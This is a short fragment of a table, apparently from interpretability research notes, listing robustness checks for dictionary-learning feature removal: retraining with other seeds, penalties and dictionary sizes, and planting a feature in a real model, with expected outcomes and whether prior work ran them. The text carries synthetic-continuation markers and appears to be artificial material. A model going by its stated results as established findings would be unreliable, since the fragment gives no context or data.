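| Retrain with other seeds, penalties and dictionary sizes | Removal results should hold | Removal results should hold | Removal results should hold | Removal results should hold | Latent may split | Delisle and Tan, seeds only, without removals |
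| Plant the feature in a real model | Tests should return this column | Tests should return this column | Tests should return this column | Tests should return this column | Tests should return this column | Apparently not run |
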